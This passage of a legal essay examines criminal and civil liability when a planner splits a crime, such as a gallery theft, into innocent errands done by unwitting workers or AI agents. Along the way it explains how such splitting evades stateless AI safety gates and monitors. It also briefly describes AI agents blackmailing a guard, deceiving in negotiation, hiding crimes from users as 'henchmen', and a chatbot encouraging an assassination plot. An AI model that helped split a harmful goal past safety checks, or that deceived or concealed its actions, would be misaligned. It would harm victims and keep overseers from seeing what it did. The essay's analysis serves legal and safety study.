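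The rule also covers paperwork. In *Butt* (1884), the court convicted a man of falsifying his employer's accounts after he gave false information to the bookkeeper, who entered it without knowing it was false. An employee who got six unsuspecting colleagues to make one false entry each would be in much the same position.

The High Court of Australia considered a more complicated delivery. In October 1999 Anthony Pinkstone sent two boxes to Perth from an airline's cargo counter in Sydney. One contained 725 grams of methylamphetamine. The airline's staff didn't know this, and both sides agreed that anything they did with the box counted as Pinkstone's own act. But in Perth, a police officer in an airline uniform handed the box to the man who came to collect it. Pinkstone argued that the police had therefore supplied the drug and that he was guilty only of attempted supply, which carried half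 the maximum sentence for supply.

Justices McHugh and Gummow agreed that the officer was not Pinkstone's instrument. The court still upheld the conviction by four votes to one, because the state's drugs law defined "supply" to include sending. The crime was complete once the airline had carried the box to Perth and unloaded it.

A planner's liability may change when a hired worker becomes suspicious and goes to the police. In *Johnson* (1841), a servant reported a planned burglary and, at the request of the police, opened the house to the intruder. The court acquitted the intruder of burglary because the servant had opened the house lawfully. Similarly, a worker who finishes a job under police direction may stop being the planner's instrument. The planner would probably lose the paintings, but prosecutors might be left with a lesser charge, such as attempt, and the planner with a shorter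 sentence.

A worker who knows the whole plan isn't an innocent agent, so the planner may be an accessory rather than a principal. This rarely helps the planner because, as Krook notes, UK law allows prosecutors to charge an accessory as a principal.

A planner also gains little by telling workers only part of the plan. In *Richards* (1973), a woman hired two men to beat up her husband. They were convicted of wounding him, and she was convicted of a more serious offence because she had intended worse injuries. The Court of Appeal reduced her conviction to match theirs. The House of Lords rejected that approach in *Howe* (1987), so in English law the planner can be guilty of a more serious crime than the worker.

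### Crimes that seem to need the planner in person

*Cogan and Leak* (1975) is the best-known hard case. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife. She didn't consent, but Cogan believed she did. A jury convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it.

Shortly before the appeal, the House of Lords had decided in another case that a real belief in consent, even an unreasonable one, was a defence to rape. The Court of Appeal therefore quashed Cogan's conviction but upheld Leak's. *Regina v Cogan and Another*, a digest of the decision, calls the result for Cogan an "acquittal", which can wrongly suggest that the jury cleared him. Leak petitioned the House of Lords, and ICLR's *R v Cogan*, the law reporters' entry, lists the petition as dismissed.

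The court gave two reasons for upholding Leak's conviction. The first was that Leak's wife had been raped, whatever Cogan believed, and that Leak had brought it about. This made Leak guilty as an accessory, which is how he was charged. The second was that prosecutors could have charged Leak as the principal, acting through Cogan.

Critics objected mainly to the second reason. A charge against Leak as principal would have had to allege that he himself had sex with his wife without her consent. He hadn't, and at the time English law didn't treat that as rape when a husband lived with his wife. (The House of Lords abolished this exemption in 1991.)

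Alldridge sees a wider problem with conduct-crimes such as rape, theft and burglary, which consist of doing a particular act. The unwitting person does the whole forbidden act in a conduct-crime, whereas in a result-crime that person completes something the planner started. The rule is hardest to apply when only certain people can commit the crime, or when its definition requires the offender to act personally.

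Burglary, for example, requires the offender to enter a building as a trespasser, which raises the question of whether someone who sends a child or a trained monkey through a window has entered. A court decided in 1911 that a man who sent his dog onto someone else's land had not entered it himself. By the same reasoning, a planner who sent an unwitting worker into the gallery could argue against a burglary charge, though this wouldn't be a defence to every other charge.

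Timing is also a problem, because criminal law usually requires the guilty mind and the act to occur together. Alldridge gives the example of Fagin, who sends boys out to steal handkerchiefs in *Oliver Twist*, and supposes that he is asleep when a boy takes one. To convict Fagin of the theft, a court would have to look at what he intended when he sent the boy out. Courts already judge accessories this way, so Alldridge concludes that Fagin procured the theft rather than committed it. The same problem arises if a planner's subtasks take two weeks to carry out.

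Alldridge's main objection concerns legality, the principle that courts may punish people only for conduct that clearly falls within a defined crime. He argues that doing something equally bad isn't enough. If the charge states that Leak had sex with his wife, and he didn't, a conviction rests on a fiction. Alldridge would instead convict Leak as an accessory to the wrongful act, even though Cogan has a personal excuse. The planner's guilt would then depend on the forbidden act, and courts would not need to find a guilty principal.

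The American scholar Sanford Kadish, whom Alldridge quotes, considers these limits "wholly technical". He argues that if it is fair to punish someone for helping a guilty person commit a crime, there is no moral reason to spare someone who causes an unwitting person to do the same thing. Kadish is persuasive about what planners deserve, and Alldridge also wants them punished, but he objects to judges stretching a crime's definition to do it. A clear statute would answer most of Alldridge's objection, because people could then know in advance that causing someone else's act can make them guilty.

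### Five statutes compared

Many legal systems now have such a statute. The table compares five, including the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted for US states to adopt or adapt.

| Provision | What makes the planner guilty | Must the other person be innocent? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, 2.06(2)(a) | Causing another person's conduct, with the guilty mind that the offence requires | Yes, "innocent or irresponsible" |
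| US federal law, 18 U.S.C. 2(b) | Wilfully causing an act that would be a federal offence if the planner "or another" did it directly | No |
| Australian Criminal Code, 11.3 | Procuring conduct that would be an offence if the planner did it, with the guilty mind for each physical element | No |
| German Criminal Code, section 25(1) | Committing the offence "through another" | The text doesn't specify |
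| Rome Statute, article 25(3)(a) | Committing an international crime through another person | No, it expressly doesn't matter |

A planner may benefit from the difference between the Australian and American wording. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of someone who uses threats to make a government official abuse their office. If only officials can commit the offence, section 11.3 doesn't cover the person making the threats, because the official's conduct would not be that crime if a non-official did it. For the same reason, the section implies that Leak could not have been a principal.

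Under US federal law, a planner who uses an official to commit a crime can be convicted even if only an official could commit it directly. The words "or another", which Congress added in 1951, make it enough that the act would be a crime if the official did it. The Model Penal Code similarly allows a court to convict a planner who couldn't legally commit the offence alone, unless this would defeat the purpose of exempting the planner.

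The last column of the table matters when a planner has hired many people. Under the Australian provision, prosecutors don't have to prove that the person who did the act was innocent. If a planner used 20 workers and the police can find only three, the case can succeed without proof of what the other 17 knew. Prosecutors still have to prove that the planner caused the conduct and had the guilty mind.

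German courts and the International Criminal Court have extended these rules to leaders whose subordinates are also guilty. In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that members of East Germany's National Defence Council had committed killings at the border through the guards who fired, although the guards were also criminally responsible. The reasoning relies on the leaders' control of an organisation that would carry out their orders. Someone who hires five strangers through a marketplace has no such control, since any of them can turn the job down.

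### When a planner tries to call it off

A planner who has second thoughts may find an innocent agent harder to stop than a guilty one. The High Court of Australia considered this in *White v Ridley* (1978). The accused arranged for an airline to carry a box of cannabis from Singapore to Australia. After arriving in Australia, he suspected he was being watched and tried to stop the shipment, but the box came anyway. He was convicted of importing it. According to Justice Kirby's later summary, the majority's decision depended on whether he had done everything reasonably necessary to prevent the import.

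The older rule for accessories, stated in *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, looks more generous. If one man orders another to commit a murder, then expressly tells him not to, he isn't an accessory if the other man kills anyway. Repenting privately doesn't count, because the killer still believes that the order stands. Two guides from the Attorney-General's Department together cover both situations in modern Australian law. According to one of them, *11.2 Complicity and common purpose*, an accomplice's withdrawal must be "timely and effective".

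The stricter approach to innocent agents makes sense because an airline that delivers a box is still doing what the sender asked, while a hired killer who ignores a cancelled order has made his own choice. If the gallery thief had sent movers with forged papers and then decided against the theft, closing the account would not have been enough. The thief would have had to contact the movers or the gallery in time to prevent the collection.

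### A law against splitting

Innocent agency punishes the crime at the end of a plan. A US law against dividing up cash transactions punishes the splitting itself.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $100,000 could avoid the reports by making ten deposits of $10,000, each lawful on its own, like the gallery thief's errands. In 1986 Congress made it a crime, known as structuring, to divide a transaction for the purpose of evading a report (31 U.S.C. 5324). The law applies even if the money was obtained legally and the deposits are made at several banks on several days.

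*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned how much a defendant has to know to be guilty of structuring. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report the payment, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. He bought cashier's cheques from several of them, each for less than $10,000, and a jury convicted him.

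The Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four. The penalty then applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", and the majority decided that this required proof that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that people may have less sinister reasons to split up their cash. She described a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, hoping to make a tax audit less likely.

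Later that year, Congress gave structuring its own penalty provision without the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and split the money to avoid it, but no longer that the defendant knew this was a crime.

The amended law still depends on purpose, which is hard to infer from a pattern of deposits, so investigators can pursue innocent people even with a precise law and a numerical threshold. In 2013 the tax authorities seized about $35,000 from a Michigan supermarket that had made many deposits below $10,000. Its owners explained that their insurance covered no more than $10,000 in cash, and the government eventually returned the money. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from an illegal source or money structured to hide another crime.

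Structuring is also much easier to define than other kinds of splitting, because amounts of money can be added together, and there is no similar total for a van, some crates and a museum ticket. US rules require a bank to combine cash transactions that it knows are by or for the same person on the same business day. This is a stateful monitor with a one-day memory, and it works only for customers the bank can identify.

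A legislature could make it a crime to divide up requests in order to evade an AI company's safety checks. Such a law would let prosecutors bring a charge when the planned harm never happened. But most people who split up work do so for reasons unrelated to safety checks, so prosecutors would again have to prove the planner's purpose.

### A courtroom compared with a gate

Criminal law can deal with a planner who uses unwitting people because courts have information that a gate lacks.

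| | Gate | Criminal court |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One request or action | The whole plan and its result |
| When | Before the action | Usually after the harm |
| Evidence of purpose | What the user types | Messages, payments, objects and witnesses |
| Ways to learn more | The service's own records, if it has access to them | Searches, surveillance and orders to companies |
| Effect | Stops the worker's action | Punishes the planner |

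Before the theft, a service would have to pick out one dangerous customer without knowing whether there was one. The search is much easier afterward because the police know which building was robbed, roughly when, and what size of vehicle the paintings required. From those facts, they can narrow the search to a few vans.

This also gets around the two-worlds argument, in which the records of five accounts look the same whether they belong to one thief or five honest strangers. Once the paintings are gone, the two worlds differ, and the police can go and check whether the haulier and the family exist.

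Investigators can also combine records from different companies. In the Pinkstone case, federal officers photographed the boxes in Sydney, state police met them in Perth, and officers followed one box to a house. With court orders, the police could similarly collect a planner's requests from five AI companies, each of which had only one piece of the plan. This works only if the companies still have the records, so a service that deletes them quickly to protect users' privacy also leaves the police less to find.

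Even with all this evidence, the planner's state of mind can be the hardest thing to prove. Pinkstone admitted sending the box but told the jury he thought it contained jewellery. The jury needed a lengthy trial to decide whether to believe him. A gate can't cross-examine the gallery thief or search a flat for floor plans.

The gate differs from a criminal court in several ways, some of which make its job easier. A refusal doesn't accuse anyone of a crime, and a family that can't hire a van through one AI agent is only inconvenienced. A theft conviction could put them in prison for years, so courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A gate held to that standard would almost never refuse anything, but a service can reasonably refuse a request on much weaker evidence.

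A gate can also stop a plan that hasn't yet become a crime. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, and workers who don't know about the plan haven't agreed to one. English law punishes an attempt only when someone has done more than prepare. In *Geddes* (1996), the Court of Appeal decided that a man who had entered a school's toilet block with a knife, rope and tape had not yet attempted to imprison a child. By that standard, the gallery thief's five errands would almost certainly count as preparation. The Model Penal Code allows earlier intervention, after a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates a criminal purpose, and its examples include scouting the planned crime scene. A photograph of the loading bay could qualify, but only if prosecutors had other evidence of what it was for.

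Punishment comes too late for the gallery if the paintings have already been sold or destroyed. The threat of punishment may deter some planners, but mainly those who expect to be caught. It is less likely to deter someone in another country that won't extradite them. Even if the law makes the planner guilty of every break-in, a state-backed group like the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign may never face trial.

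## Who is liable when an AI agent hands out the jobs

A planner who intends a crime is liable for it even if an AI agent gave the workers their instructions. The workers and companies who help are usually not liable, because a helper's guilt depends on knowing about the crime, and they know very little when the goal is split well. The law is less settled when an AI agent brings about a crime that nobody intended.

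### What a helper has to know

In the English case *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a builder illegally sold a house for more than his licence allowed, and prosecutors accused three solicitors of helping him. Two didn't know about the extra payment, so they weren't guilty. The third did know, and not realising that it made the sale illegal didn't excuse him. Under the judgment, which Krook quotes, a helper is guilty only if he knows "the essential matters which constitute the principal offence".

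A helper can be guilty without knowing every detail of the crime. In *Maxwell* (1978), a man guided a car to a pub in Northern Ireland, knowing that the people in it planned a terrorist attack but not that they would use a bomb. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because a bombing was one of the crimes he had expected. But a general suspicion isn't enough. In *Bainbridge* (1960), a man bought cutting equipment that burglars later used on a bank. The court held that a helper must know what type of crime the others have in mind, not just that they are doing something illegal.

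By this standard, the worker who photographs the gallery's loading bay isn't guilty, even if they suspect the customer has bad intentions. They would be guilty if the customer told them the pictures were for a break-in, even without mentioning the date or the paintings.

A worker might try to stay safe by asking no questions. Courts limit this tactic with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out a test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. A company had copied a rival's fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. Under the test, a person is wilfully blind to a fact if he or she:

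- believes there is a high probability that the fact exists, and
- takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

Knowing that there is some risk is not willful blindness, and neither is carelessly failing to notice one. *Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Supreme Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and courts have since applied its test in criminal cases.

The photographer would meet both parts of the test by noticing that the customer keeps asking for pictures of the locks, concluding that a burglary is likely, and telling the customer not to explain. A photographer who takes the same pictures without suspecting anything meets neither part. The doctrine therefore gives workers a reason to stop once they are suspicious, but little reason to become suspicious.

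### Suppliers of ordinary goods and services

The van company, the marketplace and the AI developer are like businesses that sell ordinary goods to criminals. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), suppliers had sold sugar, yeast and cans to people who ran illegal stills. The Supreme Court held that the suppliers hadn't joined the distillers' conspiracy, since the evidence didn't show that they knew about it.

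*Direct Sales v. United States* (1943) reached the opposite result. A mail-order company sold morphine to a doctor in South Carolina, although federal officials had told it that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This doctor eventually bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The company had also encouraged large orders with discounts. The Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy and stressed that morphine, unlike sugar, is a restricted product, so huge orders for it are much stronger evidence of a crime.

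In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California court considered a man who ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. It upheld the dismissal of the conspiracy charge because his knowledge didn't prove that he intended to further their business. The court listed circumstances in which a jury could infer that intention from a supplier's knowledge:

- The supplier has a stake in the crime, for example by charging criminals more.
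- The goods or services have no legitimate use.
- The customer buys far more than any lawful business would need, or illegal customers make up a large share of the supplier's sales.

The court also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough when the crime is a serious one.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, compares two more recent American prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified ads site, edited prostitution ads to hide what the ads were selling and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. According to its 2014 indictment, FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. But it gave those pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

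The Supreme Court took a similar approach to online platforms in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case. Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Google and Facebook had helped Islamic State by letting it use their services. The Court rejected the claim, holding that liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

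English law is stricter than US law with a supplier who knows about the crime. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator let an overloaded lorry onto the road, and the court convicted his employer of helping with the driver's offence. One judge said that a person who knowingly sells a gun for a murder can be guilty even if he cares only about the money. So an indifferent supplier may be guilty in England but not in the United States. But the supplier still has to know about the crime, and splitting a goal into subtasks is designed to hide it.

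| Helper | Position in the gallery plan | What could make the helper liable |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer | Knows which building to photograph | Learning that the pictures are for a break-in, or strongly suspecting it and avoiding the answer |
| Marketplace | Hosts ordinary jobs at ordinary prices | Staff rewriting a posting they know is criminal so that it passes the marketplace's rules |
| AI developer | Provides a general assistant on the same terms to everyone | Staff learning of the plan and helping, or designing the service to attract criminals |

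The marketplace has the weakest legal position of the three if enough of its other business is illegal. In the February study of RentAHuman, about 12% to 17% of the postings raised security concerns. Many of those may have broken only a website's rules, so the illegal share is probably far below the "large share" in *Lauria*. A marketplace that made most of its money from bulk fake accounts would face a much greater risk of liability.

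US prosecutors have also given AI developers some reassurance. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official, speaking about cryptocurrency and other digital assets, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Just Security expects a similar approach to AI because he described the law as technology-neutral.

### An AI agent between the planner and the workers

Suppose the thief has an AI agent send the forged paperwork that brings unsuspecting movers to the gallery. An AI agent can't have a guilty mind in law, so it is an innocent participant like the movers, and using it doesn't change the thief's guilt. Just Security describes the user's liability as "essentially unchanged" by AI's involvement.

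Lawyers can reach this result in more than one way. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) calls an AI system the "quintessential" innocent agent and relies on the US federal law against wilfully causing a crime. The Model Penal Code, which the paper also cites, fits less well because it refers to causing an innocent "person" to act. A court could avoid this problem by treating the AI agent as a tool, like the email program that sent the forged papers.

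Krook suggests that a user who has an AI agent commit a crime would be liable as an accessory or for conspiracy. Those forms of liability apply if a hired worker knows about the crime. If everyone else is innocent, the user is guilty as a principal rather than an accessory, and there is no conspiracy, because conspiracy requires an agreement with another person and an AI agent isn't one.

Krook describes a 2023 English case in which a man entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot companion about his plan, and it had called the plan "very wise". The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement contributed to the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot or its developer was to blame, which was not necessary to punish the man.

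The planner's liability is less clear if the AI agent goes further than the planner wanted. Suppose the thief asks for help with the theft, and the agent blackmails a guard into unlocking a door. Krook relies on *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), which made a person who joined one crime guilty of a companion's further crime if he had foreseen it as a possibility. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Jogee* (2016), so foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent to assist or encourage the further crime. Both cases involved human companions, so a court would have to adapt them for an AI agent.

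### Krook's 20 outcomes

Krook uses five scenarios to show that criminal law has a gap. In each, he considers the liability of the user, the AI agent, its developer and a hired worker. He marks the AI agent as not liable in any of them. This table gives his answers for the other three parties.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent turns to crime on its own | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
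| User asks for a crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users share an AI agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| User directs a team of AI agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts one outcome with clear liability, ten where liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. These totals match the table if "unlikely" counts as conditional and "very unlikely" as no liability.

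This count is weak evidence of a gap. Five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the AI agent itself, and the law's inability to convict a van used in a crime isn't considered a gap either. Another is for a user who is guilty but whom the police haven't identified, as in many burglaries. The other three are for the user and developer when an AI agent commits a crime on its own, and for the developer when a user directs a team of AI agents. Krook also counts each party separately, so a crime with one guilty planner and three innocent parties adds three outcomes without liability. The count therefore can't show how often a crime would leave nobody liable.

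Some of the law behind the count also needs correcting. *Jogee* narrows the liability of users whose AI agent or fellow users go further than they intended, so Krook's gap is slightly wider than he describes. The one clear "yes" is unaffected, because that user intended the crime.

The gap is also narrower than Krook suggests. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, someone who helps in the belief that a crime will happen can be guilty even if it never does. Krook writes that helpers are generally immune if the user decides not to go ahead with a bank robbery, citing a 2006 Law Commission report. But that report recommended changing the law, and Parliament did so in the 2007 Act.

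The developer's liability for criminal negligence is also doubtful in Krook's bank robbery example. English law punishes gross negligence that causes a death, but robbery and theft require dishonesty, so a developer can't commit either by being careless.

### When nobody intended the crime

The gap is most serious when an honest user's AI agent commits a crime, as in Krook's example of an agent that sets up a pyramid scheme when its user asks for money. Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar problem in civil law, where a user asks an agent for a report on market trends and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can say it made a general-purpose tool.

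One could reply that no crime occurred, because theft requires both an act and a guilty mind. If nobody was dishonest, the victim suffered a loss rather than a theft, and can sue for compensation as after an accident. Krook answers that victims would still suffer an injustice and nobody would have a reason to prevent the next case. This is a good argument for making someone pay, but a weaker one for imprisonment.

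Dishonest users could exploit any such gap by pretending to be honest ones. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn in *Law-Following AI* about "AI henchmen", loyal AI agents that would break the law whenever it served their user. A henchman might hide its crimes from the user, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. The gallery thief would find this defence harder to use, because the thief divided up the plan personally and the record contains separate orders for a van, crates, uniforms and a photograph of the loading bay. Someone who lets an AI agent divide up the plan has a better excuse, but has to reveal more of the goal to a model that may refuse it.

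In *The Phantom Agent*, one of several proposals for closing the gap, Gervais and Nay argue that courts can attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people who built, deployed or used it, much as they hold employers responsible for their employees' work. Courts wouldn't need to decide whether the agent has intentions. On this view, people who give an AI agent more freedom take on more of the risk. Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which AI agents faced repeated obstacles and never drifted from their objective. In a separate experiment, agents used deception to negotiate. Gervais and Nay argue that companies that know about such behaviour can't easily dismiss the resulting harm as an accident.

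Attribution suits contracts and compensation because neither usually requires a guilty mind. A recent dispute over rents shows that using software as an intermediary need not defeat a claim. Tenants accused landlords of fixing prices by sharing private data with RealPage and following its software's recommendations. Mukherjee and Chang report that a federal court let the main claims proceed and that dozens of landlords agreed to settlements totalling about $142 million.

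Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law is harder. They would use it sparingly, mainly against people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems, and they suggest new offences of creating an unjustifiable risk. This approach could work for an AI agent that endangers lives, but it would do little to help the gallery, because recklessness isn't enough for theft.

Krook would go further and make users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so they could be convicted without a guilty mind. For workers, this seems likely to do more harm than good. The photographer can't see the rest of the plan, so the threat of punishment would mostly scare people away from honest jobs. Krook's proposed duty to check suspicious requests is more reasonable, at least in obvious cases, such as when a stranger wants to pass a large sum through a worker's bank account.

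O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break important laws, whatever their users want. Legislators could support this by imposing duties on those who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. The case for the proposal is strongest for governments' AI agents, since government officials often have legal immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how far to extend it to private users.

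An AI agent that follows the law would refuse to blackmail a guard, but it could carry out all five of the gallery errands, since each is lawful. If lawmakers applied the rule in *Johnson v Youden* to AI agents, the agent that books the van, like the photographer, would have to refuse only if it had enough information to recognise the crime. This proposal therefore does more to stop AI agents from choosing illegal methods than to stop users from splitting up a harmful goal.

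### What liability adds to a gate

A gate works only on requests that reach it, whereas liability covers what the planner does through every company and worker. Liability can also make companies more careful, but O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on it. Victims may not discover what an AI agent did or be able to prove that it caused their loss, and a company without enough money can't pay for the damage. For example, a small marketplace could go bankrupt long before paying for a stolen collection of paintings.

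Liability can also fall on whoever is easiest to find. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Unlike the driver, a hired worker in the gallery plan might have done nothing wrong, but Krook points out that when the police can't identify the user, they would have a strong incentive to blame workers.

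Better records would make it easier to find the person responsible. Gervais and Nay propose that regulators require companies to log what their AI systems do and review incidents. If a company couldn't reconstruct its system's behaviour, a court could assume the missing facts were unfavourable to the company. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but an assistant that books vans would not normally count as high-risk.

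How long a company keeps its records matters because a split goal can take weeks to carry out. O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI deletes ChatGPT's temporary chats after 30 days. If the thief ordered the photograph in such a chat and stole the paintings six weeks later, the request would already be gone. A court can order a company to stop deleting records, as one did to OpenAI in a 2025 copyright case, but only after a case has begun.

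A log is also of limited use unless it helps identify a person. Krook discusses proposals to give every AI agent an identifier tied to a human owner. He doubts that punishing an identifier would deter anything, since a user can create a new one. But an identifier could be used to trace the planner if the service had verified the owner's identity.

### Whether a whitelist helps the company that runs it

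If the gallery sued the AI company for negligence, it would first have to persuade a court that the company owed it a duty to prevent a stranger's theft, which is difficult. The court would then ask whether the company had taken reasonable care. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a sound safety design should count in a developer's favour, especially if it follows recognised standards. A user who deliberately gets around good safeguards may also break the causal link between the developer and the harm. But manufacturers have to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and after so much published research, a developer would struggle to argue that task splitting was unforeseeable.

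A whitelist is better evidence of care when it would have prevented the harm. One common test of negligence, which Krook mentions, compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it should prevent. A company should take the precaution if

$$B < \Delta P \times L$$

where $B$ is its cost, $\Delta P$ is the reduction in the probability of harm, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose one van hire in 10,000 is for a $2 million theft. The expected loss is then $200 per hire, so a $5 check that prevented every theft would be well worth it. But if 99 in 100 thieves would get a van elsewhere, the check prevents only $2 of loss per hire, and leaving it out isn't negligent. The result is very different for a necessary step that only the company controls, because a company that leaves such a step unblocked has much less of an excuse.

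A company's safeguards can expose it to liability by giving it knowledge of risks. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer as knowing about any risk its system had flagged. Under that rule, a company with a sensitive monitor could be worse off than one that did no monitoring. Existing criminal law is less strict. In the earlier example of a monitor with about 1,075 false alarms for each real catch, an alert means about a 0.1% chance of a harmful plan, far below the "high probability" in *Global-Tech*.

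Some records would be much more damaging. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to help rob the gallery, the gate refuses, and the same account then orders a photograph of the gallery's loading bay. A stateless gate would approve the second request even though the first, which explains it, is in the company's own log. In a negligence case, the gallery's lawyers would ask why nobody had connected the two. If an employee had read both requests and let the work continue, the company could be accused of knowingly helping.

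Switching off the log would be a poor solution, because a company that did so believing users were planning crimes would be taking the kind of deliberate action that *Global-Tech* describes. Gervais and Nay go further, arguing that courts could infer wilful blindness when a company deliberately declines to test its system in a high-risk setting. Under *Global-Tech*, though, prosecutors would still have to show that the company already believed the harm was highly probable. A company that never kept a log and never suspected anything in particular would probably be safe from that accusation, which gives companies some reason not to look. Legislators could reduce that incentive by protecting companies that promptly investigate serious warnings, even if they sometimes reach the wrong conclusion.
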